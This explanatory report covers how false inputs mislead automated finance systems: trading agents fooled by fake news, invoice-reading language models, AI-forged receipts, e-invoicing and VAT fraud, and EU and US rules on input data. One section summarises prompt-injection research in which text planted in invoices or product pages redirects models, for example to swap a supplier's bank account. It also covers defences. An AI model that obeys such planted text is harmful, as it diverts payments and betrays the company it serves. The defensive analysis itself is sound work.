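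*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also found that a team of agents can reduce the damage from an attack. When 45% of the social media posts the software read were false and negative, a single agent's one-month return was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the attack. The drop was 3.6 points for a team with one coordinator and 2.2 points for a team with two. But the test covered only Apple shares in November 2021, a month that the model's training data may include.

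A changed decision does not always cost money. In the tests by Na and colleagues, the typical successful attack with false news left the portfolio's final value unchanged, often because it did not change what the agent held. Wang and Saxena repeated false good news for six stocks over two months, and the victims ended up $1,309 better off on average on a $10,000 account because the market rose. The victims had also taken larger risks than they would have chosen, and would have lost money in a falling market.

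### Many agents reading the same feed

In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts to trade shares. Two other US brokers, Interactive Brokers and Public.com, have also introduced AI agents, according to Wang and Saxena, although the title of the Interactive Brokers announcement describes its version as "controlled by the client". Members of Congress have asked the SEC how it will supervise such trading.

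Wang and Saxena worry most that thousands of agents could read the same false post and place the same order within seconds. In their backtest (a replay of past prices), each false report of good news led an agent with $20,000 to spend, half of it borrowed, to buy about $16,000 of shares. If 10,000 such agents reacted together, they would buy about $160 million. Several billion dollars' worth of Apple shares typically trade in a day, so these orders might move Apple's price only slightly and briefly, but they could move a small company's price sharply.

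Customers' agents would probably react differently to many false reports, because their holdings and settings differ. In the main experiment, invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. In another test, an agent with cautious settings changed 28% of its decisions, compared with 70% for one with aggressive settings. Extreme claims, such as an arrest, are the greatest danger because they worked on every stock. Nobody has published the number of agents in use or simulated how their combined orders would move a price.

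### Verifying the source

An agent could act only on news whose origin it can verify, such as a company's filings in the SEC's public database. This would stop the attacker in Wang and Saxena's experiment, who has only a public account. But true news often appears elsewhere first. A US company normally has four business days to file notice that its finance chief has resigned, and by then the share price will have moved.

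The check has to verify an item's origin without relying on the source named in the item. In the forecasting study, a list of 2,000 approved publishers blocked every false article from an unknown site without reducing accuracy. When the researchers put an approved publisher's name on the same articles, 77% of the eligible forecasts changed. A digital signature from the publisher would prevent this kind of forgery.

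But source verification alone would not have prevented either incident. The 2013 tweet came from AP's genuine account, and the 2025 story came from the real CNBC and Reuters. Even a digital signature might not have revealed that AP had lost control of its account.

### Requiring a second source

A second-source rule makes the agent wait until another source confirms the report. It would have worked well in 2013, when the false report came from a single account and no other news organisation could confirm it. In 2025 a rule that only counted organisations would have let the agent buy at 10:20, when Reuters repeated CNBC's report and the price was close to its peak.

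A better rule is to trace each report to its origin and count reports with the same origin as one. The origin of the tariff headline should have been Hassett's interview, and anyone who checked the recording would have found that he had not made the reported statement. News items rarely include their origin in a form that software can read, so an agent would often fail to find it and should then treat the claim as unconfirmed.

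Counting also fails when one attacker can publish many items. Lu and Zhang had a program make a separate forecast from each article and take the median, the middle value. With seven forecasts, four false articles are enough to determine the median. One false article had practically no effect, but five changed 52% of eligible forecasts.

More news does not help unless it bears on the false claim. Wang and Saxena surrounded a false report with up to 240 other headlines, none of which contradicted it, and the report still changed the decision every time. They did not test genuine reports about the same company that contradicted the false one. Doing so would test a second-source rule much more fairly.

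### Delays and position limits

Delaying a trade gives other people time to expose a false report. Waiting half an hour would have avoided both the 2013 and the 2025 episodes. When the news is true, however, the delay results in a worse trade.

Suppose that if a report is true, an agent that sells at once instead of half an hour later saves 1% of the position. If the report is false, the agent sells near the bottom and buys back 4% higher. If *q* is the share of such reports that are false, selling at once is better only if (1 − *q*) × 1% is more than *q* × 4%, so *q* must be below 20%. It is probably far below 20% for signed company filings but may be well above 20% for anonymous posts, and an attacker can raise it at almost no cost by posting more false reports.

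Wang and Saxena object that the chance to profit from news disappears within seconds or minutes, which is a good reason for a professional trading firm to avoid delays. An ordinary investor's agent loses less by waiting, because it will usually be slower than those firms and much of the price change will have happened before it can trade.

Exchanges impose their own delays, but for much larger falls. US exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. The 2013 fall was only about 1%, and the 2025 headline made prices rise.

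A position limit caps how much the agent may trade on an unconfirmed report. It is the easiest of these measures to apply because nobody has to know whether the report is true. If a false report leads an agent to buy $16,000 of a stock that drops 5% after the correction, the agent loses $800. With a limit of $2,000, it would lose $100. The limit also cuts the profit from true reports by the same proportion until somebody confirms them.

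*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that smaller positions help limit the harm from false news. Two agents traded about 100 stocks for a month. One chose its own steps and earned 11.6% with genuine news, 7.8% with no added news and 5.3% with false news. The other followed a fixed sequence of steps and earned 5.8% with false news. Its largest loss from a peak was 1%, compared with 4.9% for the first agent. Yan and colleagues attribute this to its built-in constraints, not to any ability to recognise false news. On average it invested 27% of its money, compared with 69% for the first agent.

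The limit has to be in the broker's software or in a separate program, where text in the news feed cannot change it. It should also apply to each day's total for each stock, because an attacker could get around a limit on single trades by posting several false reports. Brokers see all their customers' orders, so they could add a check that no customer can make. If hundreds of agents suddenly place the same order, the broker could hold those orders for a few minutes while a person looks for the source of the news.

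## Forged invoices, hidden instructions and signed records

A trading agent has little evidence to check a false news report against. A company that uses a language model to process invoices has more, because it usually has records of what it ordered, what arrived and which bank account its supplier uses. These records don't prevent a wrong payment if the software pays the invoice before checking it against them.

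For example, a company orders 40 office chairs at €200 each. The supplier sends a PDF invoice for €8,000 plus €1,760 of value added tax (VAT) at 22%, a total of €9,760.

1. A language model reads the PDF and fills in fields for the supplier, the amounts and the bank account.
2. A program looks for the matching order and delivery note.
3. The software proposes to pay €9,760 and to deduct €1,760 of VAT.
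4. A person approves the proposal, or the software pays automatically because the amount is below a limit.

A business deducts the VAT on its own purchases from the VAT it charges its customers and owes the state the difference. A false invoice can therefore cost the company, the state or both money.

The model can fail by misreading the invoice or by obeying text inside it. It can also read a forgery perfectly.

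| Failure | Example | A check that would catch the example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The model enters the total as €9,160 | Adding the price and the VAT |
| Forged document | A fraudster sends an invoice for chairs that nobody ordered | Looking for the order |
| Instruction in the document | Text in the PDF makes the model enter a different bank account | Comparing the account with the one on file |

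### Misread fields

*Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) tested a tool called LlamaExtractor, which got 94% of fields right overall and 91% of those in the line items, the rows that list each product. At 94% accuracy, the chance of getting every field right on a 20-field invoice is 0.94^20, or about 29%, if errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in invoices that are hard to read, so the real share of invoices read without error should be higher.

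The extracted data passed 93% of consistency checks, such as whether the net amount, tax and rounding add up to the gross amount. This check would catch the €9,160, because €8,000 and €1,760 make €9,760, but it does not cover dates or invoice numbers. A separate format check covers bank accounts. An international account number (IBAN) contains two check digits that reveal any single misread digit, but a fraudster's own account would also pass because its check digits are valid.

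Measured accuracy also depends on which invoice layouts are tested. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a collection of 75,000 Spanish electricity bills with only six layouts. A company with several hundred suppliers would need to test a model on its own invoices, because an unfamiliar layout is an out-of-distribution input.

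### AI-generated receipts

Reading documents more accurately does not protect against forgery. Image generators have made receipts easy to forge, and the most detailed figures come from AppZen, which sells software for detecting forged receipts. None of the receipts its software flagged as fraudulent in March 2025 were AI-generated. The share was about 14% in September 2025, according to *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, and 70.8% by mid-May 2026.

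Accounting Today's *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* points out that this figure is a share of flagged receipts and does not measure growth in fraud. Employees who used to edit a template may have switched to an image generator. The share would also rise if AppZen had become better at recognising AI images, and it excludes any forgeries the software missed.

The sums involved are small. The 70.8% figure is based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, who claimed $148,143 in total, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. That averages about two receipts per employee and $100 per receipt. AppZen's co-founder, Verma Kunal, says that fake receipts are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts and that employees keep the amounts low enough for automatic approval, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts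 Taken over by Generative AI*.

Official figures on fictitious invoices are larger but do not separate out cases involving AI. Poland's tax authority found almost 377,000 fictitious invoices in 2025, 30% more than the year before, from fewer audits, according to Infor.pl's *KSeF nie wykryje fałszywej faktury. Przedsiębiorcy wciąż muszą sprawdzać, za co płacą*. The rise could mean more fraud or better-chosen audits.

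Approval limits alone are a poor safeguard against forged receipts for $100. A company could add random checks, but if it checks 5% of small receipts and an employee submits two forgeries, it has only about a 10% chance of examining at least one of them (1 − 0.95²). Comparing every receipt with the company card statement would work better, because the bank records the shop, date and amount independently of the employee, and software can make the comparison at almost no cost. This does not work for cash purchases, so random checks are still useful for those.

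### Text that the model treats as an instruction

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the document's contents as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. The model may therefore carry out a sentence in the document that reads like an order. The sentence can be visible to human readers, or hidden so that an employee who opens the invoice would see nothing wrong. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes the hidden kind as a mismatch between what a document displays and what software extracts from it.

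*A2AS* (2025), a proposed set of security controls for AI agents, describes a hypothetical invoice whose hidden text makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. Experiments show that similar attacks can work.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested a shopping agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The agent used the Agent Payments Protocol, which protects purchases with digitally signed records, called mandates, of what the customer has authorised. Text planted in the material the agent read changed its product ranking in 100% of attempts. When the attacker instead gave the agent instructions directly, the agent exposed another account's data in 20% of cases.

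None of these attacks broke a signature, so a customer could sign a valid mandate for a product that the agent recommended only because of the planted text. But changing a ranking is easier than diverting a payment, so the 100% figure is not an estimate of how often an attacker could steal money.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that gives the model a picture of the page instead of the underlying text, so that the model cannot see anything hidden from a person. Human testers got around this by placing the instruction visibly in an ordinary-looking invoice. On one task, this worked against all four models they targeted when the models read text, and against three of them when the models read pictures. The same short invoice also worked against Claude Opus 4.7 for four different attacker goals, while more elaborate attempts that claimed authority often failed.

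These results show that the attack is possible, but they cover too few tasks to show how often it would succeed. They resemble the results for trading agents, which resisted most of the injected commands but often acted on ordinary-looking news.

Detectors have a similar gap. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that looks for hidden instructions in documents, and reports that it has a very low false alarm rate. Such a tool compares what software reads with what a person sees, so it would miss an instruction in plain sight.

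### Limiting what a bad reading can do

Neither pictures nor detectors stop every hidden instruction, so a company should assume that the model will sometimes follow one and limit the consequences. *A2AS* recommends marking the invoice's contents as untrusted and telling the model to treat them only as data. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is only a request, which the model may fail to follow.

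Limiting the model's output to fixed fields gives firmer protection. The model may return only a supplier number, an invoice number, dates, amounts and an account number, and a separate program rejects anything else. An instruction to forward the company's customer list would then have no effect, because there is no field for it. A false account number would still get through, because it looks like any other.

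To stop that, the payment program can take the account from the company's own supplier records and never from the invoice. The €9,760 then goes to the account the chair supplier gave when the company first dealt with it, whatever the model reads. The supplier records become the weak point, because suppliers sometimes change banks and fraudsters pretend to be suppliers who have. An employee should confirm each change by calling a number already on file, not one on the invoice. New suppliers have no record to compare with, so their first payment needs a separate check.

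Three-way matching, which compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, catches most forgeries from outside the company. If the company received 30 chairs, the program would withhold payment on an invoice for 40. Matching works less well for services such as consulting, which have no delivery note, and for small purchases made without an order. It also fails if an employee who can create orders and confirm deliveries is part of the fraud.

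The model should have as few powers as possible. *A2AS* suggests read-only access, so that the model can propose a payment but cannot schedule or approve one. It also suggests that a person confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts.

Many companies also require a person to approve payments above a certain amount. If the limit is €5,000, someone would have to approve the payment for the chairs. Like the HMRC staff who suspended child benefit by hand, this person needs evidence beyond the software's proposal. An approver who sees only the model's summary may miss an injected instruction, because the instruction may have altered the summary too. The screen should show the original invoice next to the order and the stored account, with any differences marked. The approval limit should apply to a running total for each supplier, like a trading agent's position limit.

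### Invoices that pass through the tax authority

Some governments require sellers to send invoices through a state platform. The buyer then receives a structured file, with each amount in its own labelled field, instead of a PDF. Most misreadings disappear because no model has to read a picture. Injection becomes harder but is still possible, because product descriptions are free text and a company may let a language model read them.

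| System | Coverage | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's Sistema di Interscambio | Most sales to businesses and consumers | 1 January 2019 |
| Poland's KSeF | Businesses with sales above PLN 200 million in 2024 | 1 February 2026 |
| Poland's KSeF | Most other businesses | 1 April 2026 |
| Poland's KSeF | Businesses with sales of up to PLN 10,000 a month | 1 January 2027 |
| VAT in the Digital Age (ViDA) | Sales between businesses in different EU countries | 1 July 2030 |

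The Polish dates come from *Invoicing rules*, published by KDPW, Poland's securities depository, and the other dates come from Forvis Mazars' *Italy*. Italy extended its system to small businesses under the flat-rate tax scheme in January 2024. EU member states adopted the ViDA rules in March 2025. These rules require electronic invoices and reporting to the tax authorities for cross-border sales, but they do not require every invoice to pass through a state platform before it reaches the buyer.

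In Poland, an invoice legally exists only once the finance ministry's platform has validated it, according to CMS's *Cross‑Border Tax Forecast 2026 in Poland*. Special modes cover times when the issuer or the platform is offline. *Poland*, a guide from the software vendor EDICOM, explains that sellers then add a QR code so the buyer can verify who issued the invoice.

By early March 2026, more than 152,000 businesses had issued over 35 million invoices in KSeF, although the law then covered fewer than 5,000 of those businesses, according to VATupdate's *Over 35 million invoices issued in KSeF since mandatory e-invoicing began* (2026). Some users had trouble logging in at first. The ministry later postponed penalties for breaking the new rules until 31 December 2027, according to Thomson Reuters' *Regulatory updates* (2026).

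KSeF checks the format of invoices. It does not check whether the sale took place or even whether the sums are right, according to Infor.pl's *Wystawienie nierzetelnej faktury ustrukturyzowanej. Czego KSeF nie wychwyci?*. It also does not verify the bank account. Buyers can look up an account themselves, because the Polish tax authority publishes the accounts that VAT-registered businesses have declared to it.

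The platform has also made it easier to deliver a false invoice. It assigns each invoice to the buyer by tax number, and the buyer cannot refuse it, according to Infor.pl's *Fałszywe, fikcyjne faktury w KSeF. Jak je wykryć i zgłosić skarbówce?*. In the summer of 2026 someone issued a false invoice for more than PLN 4 million to Kanał Zero, an online media channel, and a firm owned by the politician Sławomir Mentzen. Even if it was a joke, the issuer would owe PLN 800,000 in VAT and possibly the same amount again as a penalty, according to *Dostałeś fałszywą fakturę w KSeF?* (Królak, 2026). That liability should deter anyone the authorities can find, but not someone acting through a company with no assets.

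A false invoice in KSeF has no tax effect until the buyer enters it in its accounts. A person checking invoices would probably question one for PLN 4 million from an unfamiliar seller, but software that automatically books every validated invoice would book it unless it also checked for a matching order.

Since the end of April 2026, buyers have been able to report suspicious invoices through KSeF. They must report each invoice separately and give a reason, and they do not learn the result. Szulc (2026) warns in *Błędne zgłoszenie oszustwa w KSeF może być problemem dla kontrahenta* that a mistaken report can lead the tax office to investigate an honest supplier. A buyer who doesn't recognise an invoice should normally contact the supplier first, using contact details from a source other than the invoice.

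Polish news reports disagree about KSeF's effect on fraud. Spider's Web's *Zaczynam doceniać KSeF. Pięknie spada liczba oszustów, mamy dane* (2026) credits KSeF with a fall in fraud but also reports that one company in four has come across false invoices. Rzeczpospolita's *KSeF nie chroni przed pustymi fakturami* (2026) argues that KSeF has increased the risk of a company's tax records including invoices for sales that never took place. Both could be right, since KSeF makes it harder to impersonate a supplier but puts every invoice directly in the buyer's account. Most businesses only had to start using it in April, so it is too early to know its overall effect on fraud.

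### How a signature exposes a changed digit

A hash can show that a digit went missing in a transfer, but it does not stop a forger on its own. Someone who changes the amount on an invoice can compute a new hash and send that too. A digital signature prevents this by combining the hash with a secret:

1. The supplier's software computes the hash of the invoice.
2. It turns the hash into a signature with a private key, a number that only the supplier has.
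3. The buyer's software computes the hash of the invoice it received.
4. It recovers the original hash from the signature with the supplier's public key, which anyone may know, and compares the two.

These are the steps for RSA, a common type of signature. Other types do the comparison differently but detect the same changes.

In a simplified version with tiny numbers, the hash is the remainder after multiplying each digit of the total by its position, adding the results and dividing by 33. For €9,760 the sum is 9×1 + 7×2 + 6×3 + 0×4 = 41, so the hash is 8. The private key is 7, so the supplier calculates 8⁷ = 2,097,152, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 2, as the signature. The public key is 3, so the buyer calculates 2³ = 8, which matches the hash.

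Now a forger changes one digit and turns €9,760 into €9,860:

| | Original invoice | Changed invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Total | €9,760 | €9,860 |
| Hash that the buyer computes | 8 | 10 |
| Signature on the invoice | 2 | 2 |
| Hash that the buyer recovers from it | 8 | 8 |
| Result | Valid | Invalid |

The forger would need a signature that gives 10, and the normal way to make one requires the private key.

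With numbers this small, the scheme is easy to break. A total of €7,860 also has the hash 8, so the old signature would fit it. Anyone can also factorise 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. In practice, SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10^77 possible values and is computed from the whole invoice, including the bank account. Real RSA keys typically use a number of more than 600 digits, which no known computer can factorise.

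A valid signature shows that the invoice has not changed since someone signed it with a particular key. A certificate from a trusted body links the key to a company. Anyone who steals the key can put valid signatures on forged invoices. Like a plain hash, a signature cannot reveal a mistake the supplier made before signing.

A state platform can offer similar assurance by keeping its own copy of an invoice for the buyer to check against. Rzeczpospolita says KSeF guarantees where an invoice came from and that nobody has altered it, but the buyer still has to check that it reflects a real sale.

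### How much VAT e-invoicing has recovered

Governments introduced these platforms mainly to reduce the **VAT gap**, the difference between the VAT that is legally due and what they collect. In the EU it was about €125 billion in 2023, or 9.5% of the VAT due, according to Realtid's *EU tappar över 200 miljarder euro i skatt* (2026). The gap includes losses from bankruptcies and honest errors, so even an invoicing system that prevented all fraud would not close it. In one type of fraud, a trader buys goods VAT-free from another EU country, charges customers VAT and disappears without paying it. This costs between €12 billion and €32 billion, according to Peeters's *Developments at EU level for the fight against VAT fraud* (2026).

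Italy has the longest record of the systems described here. Its VAT gap fell from 19% in 2019 to 15% (€25 billion) in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Mind the Gap Report* (2025). The Commission says e-invoicing played a key role, but also credits the growth of card payments and the Superbonus, a 110% tax break on home improvements. The Superbonus gave homeowners a reason to insist on an invoice from builders who might otherwise have worked for cash.

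E-invoicing explains at most part of the four-point fall. The gap shrank by almost five points in 2021 alone, two years after the system became compulsory and in the middle of the Superbonus boom. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, reports that the fall in 2021–22 coincided above all with the Superbonus. Yet the Commission roughly estimates that the extra housing investment lowered the gap by only about half a point a year on average, which leaves most of the drop unexplained.

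Italy estimates that e-invoicing improved VAT compliance by around €2 billion. It also says it recovered €945 million in 2019 by stopping false VAT credits, according to VATupdate's *European Commission authorizes Italy to apply mandatory B2B e-invoicing* (2021). If a gap of €25 billion is 15% of the VAT due, the total due was about €167 billion, so these sums are worth between one and two percentage points. The estimates are probably generous, because Italy provided them when it needed EU permission to keep the system. Much of the gain may also have come in 2019, in which case it is already reflected in the 19% and explains little of the later fall.

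Trade statistics provide some independent support. After 2019, the mismatch between the sales to Italy recorded by other EU countries and the purchases recorded by Italy shrank, which suggests less cross-border fraud. VATupdate reports an average reduction of three points in the VAT gap, but that figure is for SAF-T, a standard format for sending accounting records to the tax authority, not for e-invoicing.

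One to two percentage points would still be a good result for a single measure. It also means that most of Italy's VAT gap remained after the system was introduced.

### False sales in a genuine system

An Italian investigation called "Cash Back" shows how fraud can continue within a state e-invoicing system. Prosecutors in Ancona allege that 433 companies issued about €5 billion of fictitious invoices, which more than 60,000 businesses used, according to Corriere della Calabria's *False fatture per 5 miliardi, 60 mila imprese coinvolte* (2026). The companies recorded the invoices in the system, where they appeared to be in order, with a registered seller and buyer. The allegations had not gone to trial when investigators announced them in February 2026.

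A customer first paid the invoice by bank transfer. The organisers kept the VAT and 10% of the price, and returned the other 90% in cash. These are the customer's gains and losses on an invoice for €10,000 plus 22% VAT, assuming the customer is a profitable company that pays Italian corporate tax at 24%:

| | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|
| Payment by bank transfer | −€12,200 |
| Cash returned | +€9,000 |
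| VAT deducted | +€2,200 |
| Corporate tax saved on a false cost of €10,000 | +€2,400 |
| Gain | +€1,400 |

The organisers keep €3,200 before their own costs. With the customer's €1,400, that makes €4,600, all at the state's expense. The customer also has €9,000 in cash that no longer appears in its accounts.

The usual checks fail because the buyer is part of the fraud. It can produce an order, confirm the delivery and show a real bank transfer for the exact amount. The signature and the tax authority's copy would show only which company issued the invoice. A platform that checks only the form of a claim, as the Danish refund office did, does not verify that the underlying event happened.

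Evidence outside the invoices exposed the network. The investigation began in 2023 after tax inspections of textile workshops, where inspectors noticed that the firms withdrew up to €200,000 in cash immediately after customers paid. In a newer case, which TorreSette's *Napoli, fatture false per oltre 450 milioni* (2026) reported in December, investigators near Naples used wiretaps, surveillance and bank records to identify 57 companies with no employees, which they suspect of issuing more than €450 million of false invoices. E-invoicing had been compulsory in Italy for years, so most of these invoices presumably also went through the state system.

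The records are still useful once somebody is suspicious. In a case in the Venice area, investigators used internet addresses to trace electronic invoices to the computers that had issued them. This led them to the people behind €26 million of allegedly fictitious invoices, who had hidden behind front men, according to Cosenza Channel's *Fatture false nel tessile, sequestro da 8,3 milioni*. Paper invoices would have left no such trail. Provenance therefore helped the investigation, though only after the false invoices were already in circulation.

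The tax authority could use the same data earlier. One company in the "Cash Back" case, based in a flat near Milan, issued more than €69 million of invoices in one quarter and paid no tax. If those sales carried VAT at 22%, it owed about €15 million. The state already had the invoices and could have compared them with the company's payroll records, purchases and tax payments. An inspector has good reason to visit a new company with huge sales, no staff and almost no purchases. The comparison needs to run every few weeks, because these companies often close before anyone asks for the tax.

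This comparison would produce false alarms, since an honest wholesaler can have high sales and few employees. Organisers could also make their companies look more normal by having them invoice each other. A visit is therefore a better first step than automatic blocking, which could put an honest company out of business.

Another remedy is to have the buyer pay the VAT into an account that the seller can use only for limited purposes, such as paying tax. Poland requires this for some goods and services. In the example, the organisers could no longer simply keep the €2,200, so their share would fall from €3,200 to €1,000. The customer could still claim a false cost to reduce its corporate tax, so some incentive would remain. Honest sellers would also have less cash available until their tax is due.

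## What the EU AI Act and US bank guidance require of input data

When a lender or a public authority fails to check its input data, the loss often falls on somebody else, which is one reason to regulate the data they use. The EU's AI Act does so by law. US bank regulators rely on guidance, SR 26-2, and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The Act and the guidance both deal mainly with statistical and machine-learning models and leave out most fixed-rule systems, including the data matching that HMRC used to stop child benefit.

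### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's data requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists by purpose in Annex III. The list includes credit scoring of individuals because a score determines access to money and to services such as housing and electricity, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. It also includes decisions on public benefits, including decisions to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page.

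The entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would apply this exemption only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, according to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*. The draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. A model that estimates whether an applicant will repay is therefore high-risk, while one that estimates whether her application is forged is not, although either can cause an honest applicant to be refused a loan.

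Tax assessment is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Law enforcement is, but under another recital that category does not cover administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities. *Case 5* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), a comparative study with co-authors from nine other jurisdictions, also treats tax-fraud software as outside the high-risk rules. Its part on EU law, by Leonardo Parona, relies on the exception for financial fraud. The absence of tax from the list is a firmer reason, since that exception is part of the entry on credit scoring.

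A system with a listed purpose is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as a credit-scoring model. But it may well apply to a program that reads payslips and enters the income in a form, because the Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. The lender would then have these duties for its credit model but not for the payslip program, even if that program misread the income.

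The Act also applies only to systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, a definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. A system can meet this definition without having learned from data, but a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A system that matches a list of claimants against flight records would almost certainly fall outside the Act.

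### Article 10: the data used for development

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data that developers use to train a model, choose between versions of it and test it. These data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers must also keep track of where the data came from, look for gaps and state what they assume the data measure.

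The duty to set out assumptions is well suited to cases where data are accurate but misinterpreted. A developer who had to write down what a missing return flight shows would have had to consider ferries, cancelled trips and the Irish border. Article 10 also requires data that reflect the geographical setting in which the system will be used. The blue roofs in overseas France are a problem of this kind, but the requirement does not apply to the French system, which is not high-risk because it serves a tax purpose.

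Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not cover the records a finished system uses to make decisions. A lender could train its model on perfect data and still refuse an applicant because their record is missing a digit. For high-risk systems that do not learn from data, the article covers only the test data.

### Article 26: the data on which the system decides

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose if it controls those data. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises this as a duty to ensure data quality, which is broader than the article's wording. Unlike Article 10, which requires training data to be free of errors, Article 26 sets no such requirement for input data. A false card limit of $2,000 is still relevant to a loan decision,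 and a single record can hardly be representative.

The deployer's duty to follow the developer's instructions may protect applicants better. Article 13 requires these instructions to include specifications for the input data where appropriate, and *Article 26*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to follow them. A lender that enters monthly pay when the instructions call for annual income has therefore breached its duty. A developer could also require the deployer to compare each card limit with last month's. The protection depends on what developers choose to write, however, and a developer who wants to sell a system has some reason to keep the list of checks short.

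Deployers must also monitor the system. If they find that it may present a risk, they must suspend its use and report the problem. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Registration could help outsiders discover that a system exists, but it does not involve testing the input data.

### Articles 12 and 15: logs, faults and attacks

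Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later trace how they worked. It specifies what the log must contain only for certain biometric systems, which must record, among other things, the input that led to a match. For credit scoring, it requires only a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. A log of the final scores would meet that description but would have helped little in finding the Equifax error, which was in the attributes.

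Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to requiring protection against bad input. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning and adversarial inputs.

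Article 15 may not cover an applicant who overstates her income by 6%. She alters the input to change the decision, which fits the usual description of an adversarial input. But the lender asked her for the figure, and a model that accepts it without checking is working as designed, so she has arguably not exploited a vulnerability of the system. On this reading, a lender would have to defend its model against alterations calculated to exploit a vulnerability, but would have no duty under this article to check a payslip.

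### The new dates

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

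The law also clarifies a grace period for existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A credit model that a bank is using by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Banks retrain such models regularly, and it is unclear when retraining on newer loans would count as such a change.

### SR 26-2: guidance for large US banks

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Model risk is the danger of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks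 that rely heavily on complex models.

| Subject | What the regulators recommend or recognise |
|---|---|
| Input quality | Poor inputs increase a model's risk, and testing may include a critical look at the data |
| Shared data | Several models can go wrong at once if they rely on the same data |
| Vendor data and models | The same principles apply, even if the vendor keeps its code or data secret |
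| Monitoring | Banks should check whether a model still works as clients, markets and data change |
| Use before validation | A bank can limit the model's use or watch it more closely |

The point about shared data fits credit bureaus well, because one bureau's error can reach the models for mortgages, cards and car loans on the same day. But SR 26-2 is much less specific than SR 11-7, which it replaced. SR 11-7 told banks to verify that internal and external data remained accurate and complete, and to control changes to model code. SR 26-2 refers only generally to data quality, monitoring and controls. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

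A bank that ignores SR 26-2 will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of its models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. They could act against a bank that loses heavily because it never checked its data. But wrongly refusing a few thousand borrowers might not threaten a bank's soundness, in which case those borrowers would have to rely on consumer law.

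The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can act by itself. The regulators call these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and say a bank's existing risk management should guide how it controls them. They justify the revision as a whole by citing 15 years of supervisory experience, advances in modelling and the need to adapt the effort to each bank's risks.

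### The critics' reply

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but objects that the regulators put nothing in its place. It argues that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor AI agents, so the exclusion gives less relief than it seems to. The American Bankers Association, by contrast, welcomed the guidance as leaving room for responsible innovation.

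The critic's argument is stronger on input data. Agents often work in a chain, each taking another's output as its input, so a false report that one accepts can reach the rest, as happened in the trading agents' debates. Excluding agents leaves banks without specific guidance on their newest input problem. However, detailed rules written in early 2026 might not have suited many later agents.

It is less certain that examiners will press banks on the subject. The piece notes that the Government Accountability Office considered SR 11-7 effectively a rule, and predicts that the new text will work in much the same way. But the regulators have now stated in writing that they will not criticise a bank for departing from the new text.

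The OCC announced in April that the three regulators would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Banks and the public can submit comments in response. The request could lead to new guidance, but it creates no duties.

### The Basel principles on risk data

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, asks the largest banks to produce accurate, complete and timely figures on their risks and to reconcile them with other sources, such as the accounts. These principles, published in 2013 and known as BCBS 239, apply whether the data comes from a spreadsheet or a neural network.

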